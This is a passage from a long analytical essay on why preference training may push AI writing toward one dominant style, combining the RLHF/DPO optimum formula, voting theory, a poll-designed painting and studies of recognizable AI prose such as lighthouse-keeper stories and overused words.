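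A Borda count also ignores how much each reader cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them vote against answers about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Each vote counts the same, even though the majority gains slightly and the poorer students lose a great deal.

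Training on numerical ratings would take strength of feeling into account. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard method of fitting scores to ratings converges on the average rating, so an intense dislike lowers an answer's score more than a mild one. Stech's example assumes training of this kind. But a model trained on ratings may still fail to distinguish divisive pairs of answers from those raters agree on. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 0.69 points in sharply divisive pairs and 0.68 in pairs where raters agreed.

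### From a score to a dominant answer

Premise 2 therefore holds for standard training, in which each answer gets one score even when its readers disagree. But a score difference of 0.41 is modest, and an assistant could reflect it and still write plainly four times out of ten. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show why standard training produces a different result.

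Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to maximize its average score minus the KL penalty. The penalty is β times the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the trained assistant's answers, where π(y) is the probability that the trained assistant gives answer y and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting version does.

At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires the following quantity to be the same for every answer:

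score(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(score(y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. If the reward model has fitted the votes on two answers exactly, e^score(y) is proportional to p, the share of people who prefer y. Substituting this gives the result that Slocum and colleagues prove:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

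DPO leads to the same formula, because it has the same ideal solution as RLHF. Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the vote shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of people prefer one answer, β = 0.1 turns the vote's odds of 4 to 1 into 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. At the same β, the restaurant vote of six to four becomes odds of about 58 to 1, so the assistant would write the chopsticks version 98% of the time.

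If β were 1, the exponent would also be 1, and an assistant that started with even odds would write each version in proportion to its votes. The concentration therefore comes from the low penalty that developers set for departing from the starting model. It is the same whether the vote split because people had firm but opposed tastes or because they were nearly indifferent.

Exaggerating the majority's choice is sometimes an advantage. If most disagreement comes from carelessness, an assistant that reproduced the votes would also reproduce the mistakes. Slocum and colleagues developed a method that controls variety separately from closeness to the starting model, and they suggest these mistakes are one reason why output gets worse when they push the method all the way to proportional output. In the dataset they used, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and other researchers attribute much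 of that disagreement to random error.

The formula also lets us estimate how much the earlier steps matter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the reward model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer in a diverging pair an average 79.8% chance of winning. For a pair with that percentage, the calculated, not measured, odds of the assistant writing the favoured answer at β = 0.1 are about 900,000 to 1. The model trained on every vote gave 66.3%, which works out to roughly 870 to 1. Keeping every vote therefore makes the odds about a thousand times less extreme, but the assistant would still write the favoured answer 99.9% of the time, and no ordinary user would notice the improvement.

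### What the formula leaves out

The million-to-one figure describes the optimum, which training approaches only if it runs long enough and searches well enough. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and Slocum and colleagues trained for 5,000 in one experiment. The real odds may therefore be much less extreme than the formula predicts, even when they move in the same direction.

It also assumes that the assistant was equally likely to write either answer before training. Suppose instead that it wrote the plain paragraph a thousand times as often as the chopsticks answer. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 vote for the chopsticks answer multiplies its odds by 58, but the trained assistant still writes it only about 5% of the time. With an 80/20 vote, the trained assistant would favor the chopsticks answer by about a thousand to one. A style that loses a close vote can therefore still dominate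 the output if the assistant strongly favored it before training.

The score also has to be accurate. In the three-paragraph example, the fitted scores favour the plain paragraph, although 60% of readers prefer the chopsticks paragraph to it. Training would then amplify this error and almost eliminate the majority's choice.

Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers by assuming that people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry pattern. Under that assumption, p becomes the share of people who like an answer best, so the answer with the most first choices gets the highest score. The extended formula therefore rules out, by assumption, a compromise that few people rank first but that scores higher than everyone's favourites. It supports premise 3, that output concentrates on whatever scores highest, but does not settle premise 4.

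Their experiments are consistent with the formula but don't measure the predicted odds. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using DPO at β = 0.1, and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. It kept using the same name and relationship, and both printed stories feature a Dr. Amelia and her ailing or elderly father. The training data compared chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is unlikely that many annotators chose replies because they favored the name Amelia. In a separate multiple-choice test, DPO made a model's probabilities less accurate as estimates of how often it was right. A model that gives too much probability to its preferred answer would show that kind of overconfidence.

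### How small a preference is enough

Because the exponent is so large, even a preference that annotators barely feel might change an assistant's vocabulary. Slocum and colleagues argue that when a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, for example, a fully trained assistant would still use one of them nearly all the time. But if people choose each word exactly half the time, the formula leaves the starting odds unchanged. The effect depends on how far the votes are from even, which two experiments by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward tried to measure.

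In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write pairs of abstracts for scientific papers. One abstract in each pair contained at least three words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delves" and "underscores", and the other contained none. Participants' responses were inconclusive, partly because they seemed to have become wary of abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

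For their second experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward asked Llama 3.2-3B Instruct for 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and removed any that contained the most notorious words, such as "realm". They scored the remaining versions by their use of words that this model uses much more often than its base model does. Then they chose 30 pairs, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring version of about the same length. Companies often recruit annotators in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in that region where English is an official or widely used language. About nine in ten were from Africa. They excluded nearly half of the participants for carelessness, which left 4,039 ratings.

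These ratings produced the 52.4% preference for versions rich in AI-associated words. If a reward model captured that preference exactly and the starting odds were even, the formula would turn 52.4% into about 72% at β = 0.1 and 99.99% at β = 0.01. Both results are calculations rather than findings, because Juzek and Ward did not train a model on the votes. At the lower end of the usual range for β, a preference too weak to notice in any single comparison could therefore determine nearly every choice between two wordings.

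The 52.4% is less certain than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test found a significant difference from an even split, but it treated all 4,039 ratings as independent even though each participant supplied up to 20. Their second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, also gave a highly significant result, but the test statistic they report matches a comparison with 0% rather than the relevant 50%. Their figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, giving a range of 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. The formula magnifies this uncertainty along with the preference, so at β = 0.1 the predicted share could be anywhere from 43% to 90%.

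The word "nuanced" is harder for the theory to explain. When Juzek and Ward asked Llama Instruct and the base model to continue scientific abstracts, Llama Instruct used it about 84 times as often. Under the formula, an increase that large at β = 0.1 would require about 61% of annotators to prefer the version with "nuanced". Participants in the experiment chose such versions only 46.6% of the time. Meta's annotators may have made their choices before the word became a recognized sign of AI writing, or the increase may come more from the example answers Meta used in fine-tuning than from annotators' votes.

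## When a compromise style wins, and when the majority's favourite does

An assistant trained in the usual way writes mostly in whichever style scores highest. The top-scoring style depends on both the training method and how readers rank all the styles that annotators compare, including their second and last choices. Premise 4, that a compromise style scores highest, is therefore partly a claim about readers. Invented populations of readers can show when it would be true.

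### Five groups and a plain voice

Suppose readers fall into five groups of 20% each, and each group likes restaurant scenes written in a different voice: lyrical, comic, gothic, hard-boiled or confessional. Every reader ranks a plain voice second and the other four voices equal last. A reader choosing between two voices she ranks equally picks one at random.

When annotators drawn from this population compare the plain voice with the lyrical one, the lyrical group votes for its favourite and the other four groups vote for the plain voice, which wins 80 to 20. The plain voice beats each of the other distinctive voices by the same margin. When annotators compare the lyrical voice with the gothic one, each gets the votes of its own group and the other 60% of readers split evenly, so the two voices tie.

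The Bradley-Terry model can fit these votes exactly by giving the five distinctive voices equal scores and the plain voice a score ln 4, or about 1.39, higher. Training then multiplies the starting probability of each voice by e^(score/β), a rule that Slocum and colleagues derive for any number of answers. If all six voices start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the plain voice becomes 4^10, or about a million, times as likely as any other. It then makes up 99.9995% of the output, although it is nobody's favourite.

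Vote totals from pairs of answers can't distinguish a widely loved style from a universal second choice, so a developer who looked only at the totals would have no sign that anything was wrong. A quite different population, in which 44% of readers like the plain voice best and about 11% prefer each of the others, would produce the same totals. (These shares come from extending the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to a choice among all six voices, which gives the plain voice 4 ÷ 9, or 44%.)

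The plain voice does better as tastes fragment, because each distinctive voice has fewer supporters. The table keeps the same pattern of rankings and changes only the number of equal groups.

| Equal taste groups | Plain voice's vote against each distinctive voice | Score gap | Plain voice's share of output at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.69 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9995% |
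| 10 | 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9999% |

With two equal groups, all three voices tie, so training doesn't change the assistant's starting habits. Adding a third group is enough to make the assistant write nearly all its output in the plain voice.

### When one taste is more common than the others

Now suppose that 60% of readers prefer lyrical prose, 40% prefer comic prose, and everyone still ranks the plain voice second. The lyrical voice beats both others 60 to 40, and the plain voice beats the comic one by the same margin. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put the lyrical voice about 0.27 above the plain one, which is about 0.27 above the comic one. At β = 0.1, with equal starting odds, the assistant writes lyrically about 93% of the time, plainly about 6% and comically less than 1%.

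This assistant writes in the style most readers prefer. Its prose is distinctive, and four readers in ten rank it last. Training has suppressed the minority's taste, as critics of preference training say it does, but it has not made the prose bland.

A compromise style can win even when one group has a majority. The majority's favourite would beat the plain voice in a direct vote, but reward models also learn from all the other comparisons. Suppose that 60% of readers like a lyrical voice best, and four other groups of 10% each have their own favourites. The lyrical voice beats the plain one 60 to 40 and each of the other voices 75 to 25, so its average win rate is 72%. The plain voice loses to the lyrical one but beats each of the others 90 to 10, so its average is 80%. Bradley-Terry scores follow average win rates when annotators compare every pair equally often, so the plain voice gets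 the top score. It leads the lyrical voice by about 0.37, which is enough to give it about 98% of the output at β = 0.1.

The size of group needed to prevent this follows from adding up the wins. Let n be the number of groups and s the largest group's share of readers. The plain voice loses to each distinctive voice only among that voice's own admirers, so its win rates against the n distinctive voices add up to n − 1. For the largest group's favourite, the total is

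s + (n − 2 + ns) / 2

where the first term comes from the comparison with the plain voice and the second from the comparisons with the other distinctive voices. The two totals are equal when s = n / (n + 2). With two groups, the largest needs more than half of all readers for its favourite to win. With three groups it needs more than 60%, and with five more than 71%.

### How strongly readers care

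In all these examples, the votes depend only on the order in which each reader ranks the voices. In the example with five equal groups, suppose each reader gets 10 points of enjoyment from her favourite voice, 1 point from the plain voice and none from the others. If everyone reads lyrical prose, a fifth of readers get 10 points and the rest get none, so the average is 2. If everyone reads plain prose, the average is 1. The lyrical voice gives readers twice as much enjoyment in total but loses to the plain voice 80 to 20, because the vote of a reader who would gain one point from plain prose counts as much as the vote of a reader who would lose nine.

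The plain voice can be the better choice. If it gave readers 6 points instead of 1, its average score would be three times that of any single distinctive voice, but the votes would stay the same. So two people can agree about how a population votes and still disagree about whether training has served it badly.

Training on ratings would take these differences into account if readers used the scale in the same way, but one reader's 10 may express no more pleasure than another's 7. If readers gave the plain voice 1 point, it would score below the distinctive voices, which would tie at 2. Any small advantage for one of those would then decide what everyone reads, and most readers would end up with a voice they don't enjoy at all. If readers gave the plain voice 6 points, it would win on ratings too. Switching from votes to ratings therefore removes the compromise only if readers like it much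 less than their favourite.

Choices can carry some information about the strength of preferences if people choose less reliably when they care less. Suppose that each reader's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with points of enjoyment as the scores. A reader who gets 1 point more from the plain voice than from the lyrical voice would choose the plain one 73% of the time, while a reader who gets 9 points more from the lyrical voice would almost never choose the plain one. The plain voice's lead shrinks from 80–20 to about 58–42, and at β = 0.1 its share of the output falls to about 86%. If the plain voice were worth only 0.4 points, it would lose to each distinctive voice by 52 to 48.

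Inconsistent voting makes it harder to learn what an individual likes, but it can make the vote total a better guide to how much people care. This depends on people voting inconsistently because their preferences are mild. Carelessness unrelated to preference would only add noise.

### The median reader

In the five-group example, everybody ranks the plain voice second, but it isn't a middle position between the others. Critics who say that assistants write for the average reader usually imagine a simpler case, a scale from bare to lavish prose with training settling somewhere in between. The economist Duncan Black published the best-known result about votes on such a scale in 1948. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), a set of lecture slides on Black's paper, sets out the theorem and its proof.

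Black's theorem concerns a committee that votes on every pair of proposals. It requires that the proposals can be arranged in one order, shared by all members, so that each member has a favourite and likes proposals less the further they lie from it in either direction. Black thought that numerical questions, such as the legal age for leaving school, would often fit this pattern. When they do, the median member's favourite beats every other proposal.

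Suppose five annotators judge prose on a scale from 0 (completely bare) to 10 (extremely lavish). Their favourite points are 1, 4, 8, 9 and 10, so the median is 8. If someone proposes a style at 5, the annotators at 8, 9 and 10 vote for 8 instead. If someone proposes 9, the annotators at 1, 4 and 8 prefer 8. The median beats any other rival for the same reason: at least half the voters always have their favourites at the median or on the side away from the rival.

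The winning style in this example is ornate. It is the median, the middle reader's favourite, which can be far from the middle of the scale and here is also above the average of 6.4. A population that mostly enjoys elaborate prose would choose it, which could help to explain the "eyeball kicks" in AI fiction.

The median can also be a true compromise. If 45% of readers want prose at 1, 45% want it at 9, and 10% want it at 5 and find the two extremes equally bad, the style at 5 beats each of the others 55 to 45. At β = 0.1, an assistant that started with equal odds of writing at 1, 5 and 9 would write at 5 about 79% of the time, although only one reader in ten likes that style best. But readers in both large groups might find the style at 5 lifeless and vote for it only because they dislike the opposite extreme even more.

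Vlek points out that the shape of each member's preference curve doesn't affect the result. A reader who enjoys prose far less when it moves one point from her favourite has the same effect on the median as one who barely notices the difference. Under the theorem, as in a simple vote, the strength of a preference therefore doesn't count.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to assistants, partly because Black's rule picks the proposal that wins a majority against every other, whereas Bradley-Terry scores follow average win rates. In the earlier example of three restaurant paragraphs, the readers fit Black's conditions when the paragraphs are ordered from chopsticks to good plain to clumsy. The median reader is among the 60% who like the chopsticks paragraph best, so Black's rule would pick it, but the plain paragraph gets the highest Bradley-Terry score.

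A reader's preferences may also have more than one peak. Someone who loves both very spare and very lavish prose, but is bored by anything in between, would rank a moderate style last. If most readers were like this, a moderate style would lose to both extremes.

### When readers judge on several scales

Prose varies in more than ornateness, and when readers care about two qualities at once, there may be no style that beats all the others. Vlek quotes Black's remark that, without single-peaked preferences, the absence of a winner "is by no means exceptional".

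To see how this can happen, give every style a position on two ten-point scales, one for ornateness and one for humour. Three equal groups have different favourites: plain, serious prose at (0, 0); ornate, serious prose at (10, 0); and moderately ornate, very funny prose at (5, 9). Each reader prefers the style closest to her favourite. Annotators compare three styles:

- moderate prose with a few jokes, at (5, 3);
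- moderate prose without jokes, at (5, 0);
- nearly plain prose with a few jokes, at (1, 3).

| Comparison | Plain, serious group | Ornate, serious group | Comic group | Winner, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate with jokes or moderate without | Without | Without | With | Moderate without jokes |
| Moderate without jokes or nearly plain with jokes | Nearly plain | Moderate | Nearly plain | Nearly plain with jokes |
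| Nearly plain with jokes or moderate with jokes | Nearly plain | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate with jokes |

The votes form a cycle in which each style wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin, so all three get the same score if annotators see every pair equally often. But if annotators compare the two moderate styles ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the moderate style without jokes gets the top score, and at β = 0.1 it makes up about 95% of the output. The developer's choice of pairs would then give the assistant its dominant style, and a different choice would give it another style from the same readers.

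The moderate style with a few jokes is also the exact average of the three groups' favourites, which makes it the obvious compromise, but it loses to the version without jokes by 67% to 33%. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, confirm that Black's result does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension. As a weaker replacement, they give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable if a challenger needs a 64% majority. The three separate groups evidently don't meet those conditions, since the version without jokes wins 67% of the vote.

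When tastes do meet these conditions, a style at the average of readers' tastes can still lose some comparisons, but never by enough to be replaced under a rule that requires a 64% majority. This limit protects it much less in preference training, where a rival that wins 60% of direct comparisons can become 58 times as likely as the style it beats.

### A painting designed by poll

The artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid once tried to make art from a population's pooled tastes. In December 1993, a Boston polling firm telephoned 1,001 American adults for them and asked what they liked to see in a painting, according to Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*. The artists then painted a small blue landscape with people in it to fit the answers, and called it *America's Most Wanted*. One critic, quoted in The Attic's *Art by Popular Demand*, found it "so dull, so predictable".

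The poll answers suggest that the painting is less of a compromise than it looks. In the *List of USA Survey Results*, 88% of respondents preferred outdoor scenes and 5% indoor ones. Traditional styles beat modern ones by 64% to 25%, and simple pictures beat busy ones by 71% to 17%. Blue was the favourite colour of 44%, with green second at 12%. On most of these questions, the painters followed a majority.

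Melamid told The Nation (1994) that the original idea was to paint different pictures for people with different incomes, "but we realized that there's no difference". Blue became less popular as income and education rose, but it came first in every group. A critic who finds the picture dull is therefore objecting to something most respondents said they liked. The same could be true of AI prose, so complaints that it is bland are not evidence that divided tastes made it bland.

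The poll did introduce another kind of compromise, because it asked about one feature at a time. Blue, water scenes, traditional styles and realism were each the most popular answer to a question, chosen by between 44% and 64% of respondents. If the four answers were unrelated, only about 8% of people would have chosen all of them. People who like traditional styles probably tend to like realism too, so the true figure may be much higher, but a picture that combines all the popular features may still not be popular. The features can also conflict. Sixty percent agreed that the more a painting resembles a photograph, the better, but 53% wanted to see expressive brush-strokes. Melamid found the picture agony to paint and complained particularly about the brush-strokes.

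Preference comparisons avoid part of this problem because annotators judge whole answers. A reward model could still bring it back by adding together learned bonuses for vivid detail, balanced sentences and hopeful endings, even if readers liked these features only in separate texts.

Melamid blamed the poll itself for its unsurprising results. When he and Komar worked in a studio in Bayonne, New Jersey, truck drivers and rug shoppers at the warehouse next door could watch them paint, and some offered to buy pictures that were not at all kitschy. He concluded that people may need to see examples before they know what they want. Annotators do see examples, but only of styles the assistant already writes, so they can't vote for a good comic scene if it never produces one.

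The outcome also depended on who answered. The project later ran a similar poll on its website, and in the *Web Survey Results* 40% preferred modern styles for their homes, 13% preferred traditional ones and 47% chose both. Offering "both" as an answer explains some of the change, but the majority also reversed among people who chose a side. Visitors who sought out an art project online were presumably unlike a random sample of Americans. An assistant's annotators are not a random sample of its readers either, so few other readers may accept a style that is a compromise among annotators, or most may like it best.

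### Whether readers are divided in the right way

Preference training favours a compromise only when readers are divided into several groups, none large enough for its own favourite to win, and those groups agree on a second choice. In the five-group example, every reader prefers the plain voice to the other groups' favourites. If some lyrical readers preferred a gothic scene to a plain one, the plain voice would have less support against the gothic voice. To win a majority against any rival, the plain voice needs the support of more than 62.5% of the readers outside that rival's group, who make up 80% of all readers.

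The outcome changes quickly around that point. If 70% of readers outside each group prefer the plain voice to that group's favourite, the plain voice wins every comparison 56 to 44, and at β = 0.1 it takes about 69% of the output. If 60% do, it loses every comparison 48 to 52 and its share falls to about 8%. The argument about AI prose therefore depends on whether readers who love one distinctive style would prefer plain prose to a different distinctive style, or would welcome any strong voice.

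The remaining conditions concern the developer. The assistant has to produce the compromise style often enough for annotators to judge it, and the labels have to record mainly which answer people prefer and little about how strongly. Common practice meets the second condition reasonably well. The first is less certain, because developers usually draw both answers from the same model or closely related models, which may not give annotators a real choice of voices.

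The available data don't show how readers' tastes are divided. The studies of paintings, faces and voices found large differences in private taste, which makes it plausible that readers form many small groups. But a low correlation between two people's ratings doesn't show whether they share a second choice. The Malaysian participants were willing to accept several answers, which suggests some tolerance of second choices, but they were not judging prose.

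The closest evidence on literary taste suggests a majority style more than a compromise. Marco and colleagues separated lay readers from critics. If these are real taste groups, and lay readers outnumber critics among annotators, the case resembles the 60–40 population, in which the larger group gets its favourite. But the study compared texts by measurable features and did not ask readers to rank a set of voices.

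None of these studies had the same readers choose between every pair in a set of several distinctive voices and a plain one. A developer who recorded which annotator cast each vote could run that test. In the five-group population, every annotator would consistently choose one distinctive voice over the plain one, while in the population where 44% of readers like plain prose best, 44% of annotators would have no such voice.

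## What the recognizable AI style consists of

Premise 5 holds that the prose people complain about is a compromise style. Critics who call AI prose bland usually expect such a style to have few conspicuous features, lie near the average of human writing and offend almost nobody. Counts of words and grammatical constructions can test the first two expectations, but they can't settle the premise on their own, because even an ornate, unusual style would be a compromise if few people ranked it first and few disliked it.

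### Elias and the lighthouse

Conspicuous features are easiest to find in fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending each of four current models five simple requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (including keeper, clockmaker and librarian) and one place (lighthouse). "Lighthouse" alone appears in 51.2% of the stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

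Human authors rarely choose these words. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021, and "lighthouse" is about 550 times as frequent. Among 272,600 stories written by amateurs on a Reddit forum, 235 (0.09%) mention a lighthouse and 50 mention an Elias. These amateurs were responding to specific prompts, so a fairer comparison would use people told only to write a story. Still, the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.09% of the forum's stories and 51% of the generated ones.

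The models have the lighthouse in common, but each has its own favourite name. The table gives the number of uses per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

These are small models, and few users ask for a story without saying anything about it. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts and in larger models from the same families, but give no figures for either.

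OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the only one of the four whose training data outsiders can inspect. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in its data for the stages after pretraining and counted those with at least one of the 11 words.

| Training stage | Stories | Stories with at least one of the words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

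The share of stories containing these words rises with each stage, but even in the reinforcement learning data about nine in ten contain none of them, so their frequency in the data doesn't explain their dominance. OLMo uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as the stories in its post-training data. Many of those stories are fan fiction or contain adult material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training may lead models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content, which would leave generic tales as the safest examples. Requests for fan fiction presumably also name the characters, so they teach a model little about which name to pick when the user doesn't give one.

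Preference training could in principle make a small share of stories with these words into a large one. Suppose that 3.8% of a model's stories contained one of the words before preference training, the same share as in OLMo's post-training data, and 88.3% did afterwards. Under the formula that Slocum and colleagues derived, with β = 0.1, only about 63% of annotators would have to prefer a story with one of the words to a story without. But Hamilton and Mimno did not test annotators' choices. For DPO they counted only the accepted answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, those pairs don't train a model to favor lighthouses.

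### Grammar and vocabulary

AI writing also has marked features outside fiction. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected thousands of human texts from six genres, including news, academic writing, blogs and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the model's continuation with the human author's, which removes most differences of topic and genre.

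GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. A style that matched the average of human writing would use all of these about as often as people do. A classifier that Reinhart and colleagues trained on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features labeled only 4.2% of the AI texts as human.

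GPT-4o is an old model, and styles change between versions. In the Graphite count described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had largely stopped using em dashes but still described what things aren't far more often than people do. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares a wider range of models with human writers. According to *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated reading list on the subject, the models tend to shift toward denser, more informational prose, by amounts that vary a lot from model to model.

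Editing has similar effects. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with an LLM had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. People who revised essays themselves typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

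The differences are smaller in scientific writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) associates LLMs with more negations and more adverbial clauses. But its statistical model scored only 0.65 at separating human from AI-influenced text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scientific prose is already dense, formal and impersonal, so an LLM's habits stand out less.

Some measurements do fit the word "bland". Losing half the pronouns removes much of a writer's personal experience from an essay. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models use fewer distinct words and phrases than people do, and repeat set phrases such as "one of the most". Reinhart's list also describes a study of academic texts in which GPT-4o's writing expressed more approval and admiration than human writing, while GPT-5's was emotionally flat.

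*StoryScope* (2026) examined plot, perspective and theme in stories. According to the summary in Reinhart's list, its AI stories explain their themes too much and favour tidy, single-track plots, while human authors make their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous. An AI story can therefore have showy sentences and a cautious plot. That combination might arise if annotators disagreed about dark or unresolved stories but agreed in liking vivid description, in which case the argument about divided tastes would apply only to the plot. Nobody has compared annotators' votes on plot and sentences separately.

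### What the models share and where they differ

If every company's annotators have the same divided tastes, training should lead the companies' assistants toward the same compromise. The best-known evidence of convergence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the answers say nearly the same thing.

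Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some answers shared exact wording. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to different requests are the wrong baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, and any competent writer would produce that much similarity. In answers supplied by Jiang and colleagues, pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief, already had a median similarity of 0.70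 to 0.72. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same question.

Some convergence remains. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found 61% of all same-request pairs above that level, even with a word-selection method meant to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4%, though some answers offered several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be nearly as repetitive. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowdworkers to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most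 of the submissions.

The lighthouse study is stronger on this point because it includes human stories for comparison. *StoryScope* also compares AI stories with human ones, and found that AI stories cluster in one region while human stories are more diverse.

Yet models remain easy to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five assistants had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so much of the difference lies in word choice. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased the answers, so the assistants differ in content as well.

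Those assistants date from 2024, but newer work has similar results. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, and each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster.

Assistants' answers can be very similar and still be identified almost perfectly, because embeddings mostly capture what an answer is about, while a classifier can use any small habit that a model repeats reliably. Annotators with similar tastes could explain what the assistants have in common, but so could shared training data or training on one another's output, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as possible causes. The differences are harder to attribute to annotators. Nothing suggests, for example, that Google's annotators prefer the name Elias and OpenAI's prefer Mara. Such names may have appeared in stories that scored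 well for other reasons, or each model may have already used them often before preference training.

### The case that AI prose is overwrought

One of the lighthouse stories, by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, takes place in an obsidian tower at the edge of the world. Its keeper, Elias, is "composed of salt, solitude, and the rhythmic ticking of gears". Instead of a lamp, he tends a ball of glowing nebula, described as a "violet bruise of light", that beats along with his heart. A writer who wanted to avoid offending anyone would hardly need such ornate imagery.

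Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses such passages to argue that the problem is bad taste. He builds on an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, the source of the term "eyeball kicks" mentioned earlier, about stories by DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. On Alexander's account, a model with limited ability is under strong pressure to impress raters who have little training and read quickly, so it learns a few tricks that work on them. One is to use a stock of 20 or 30 resonant words, such as "echo", "whisper" and "heartbeat". Another is to join something abstract to something concrete, as when a character's laughter pools on the floorboards, which sounds literary only when read quickly.

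Alexander compares this to school exams in Kenya. According to an essay by a Kenyan writer, pupils there learned lists of "wow words" and examiners rewarded their use. Alexander defines poor taste as using easy tricks that nearly everyone naturally likes so often that people who know the form well find them irritating.

This theory could hold even if raters didn't disagree. If they all liked the violet bruise, the model would learn to write more phrases like it. The result would be a majority style, and the readers who complain would mostly be people whose opinions the company never collected.

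In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), GPT-4.1 produced more figures of speech than any other model tested and used similes in all 100 of its texts, while the human texts used such devices in a more balanced way. Reinhart's list describes an experiment in which ChatGPT imitated ten well-known nineteenth-century authors. It exaggerated the features that people consider literary and wrote longer, more complex sentences than the originals. GPT-4o used words like "tapestry" and "palpable" in news and academic prose as well as in fiction, although Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words would pass unnoticed in some fiction.

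There is less support for the explanation that models use these tricks because their ability is limited. If it were right, larger models should use the tricks less, but Reinhart and colleagues found that the larger versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 had much the same stylistic habits as the smaller ones. However, the researchers counted grammatical features and vocabulary, and did not judge whether metaphors made sense.

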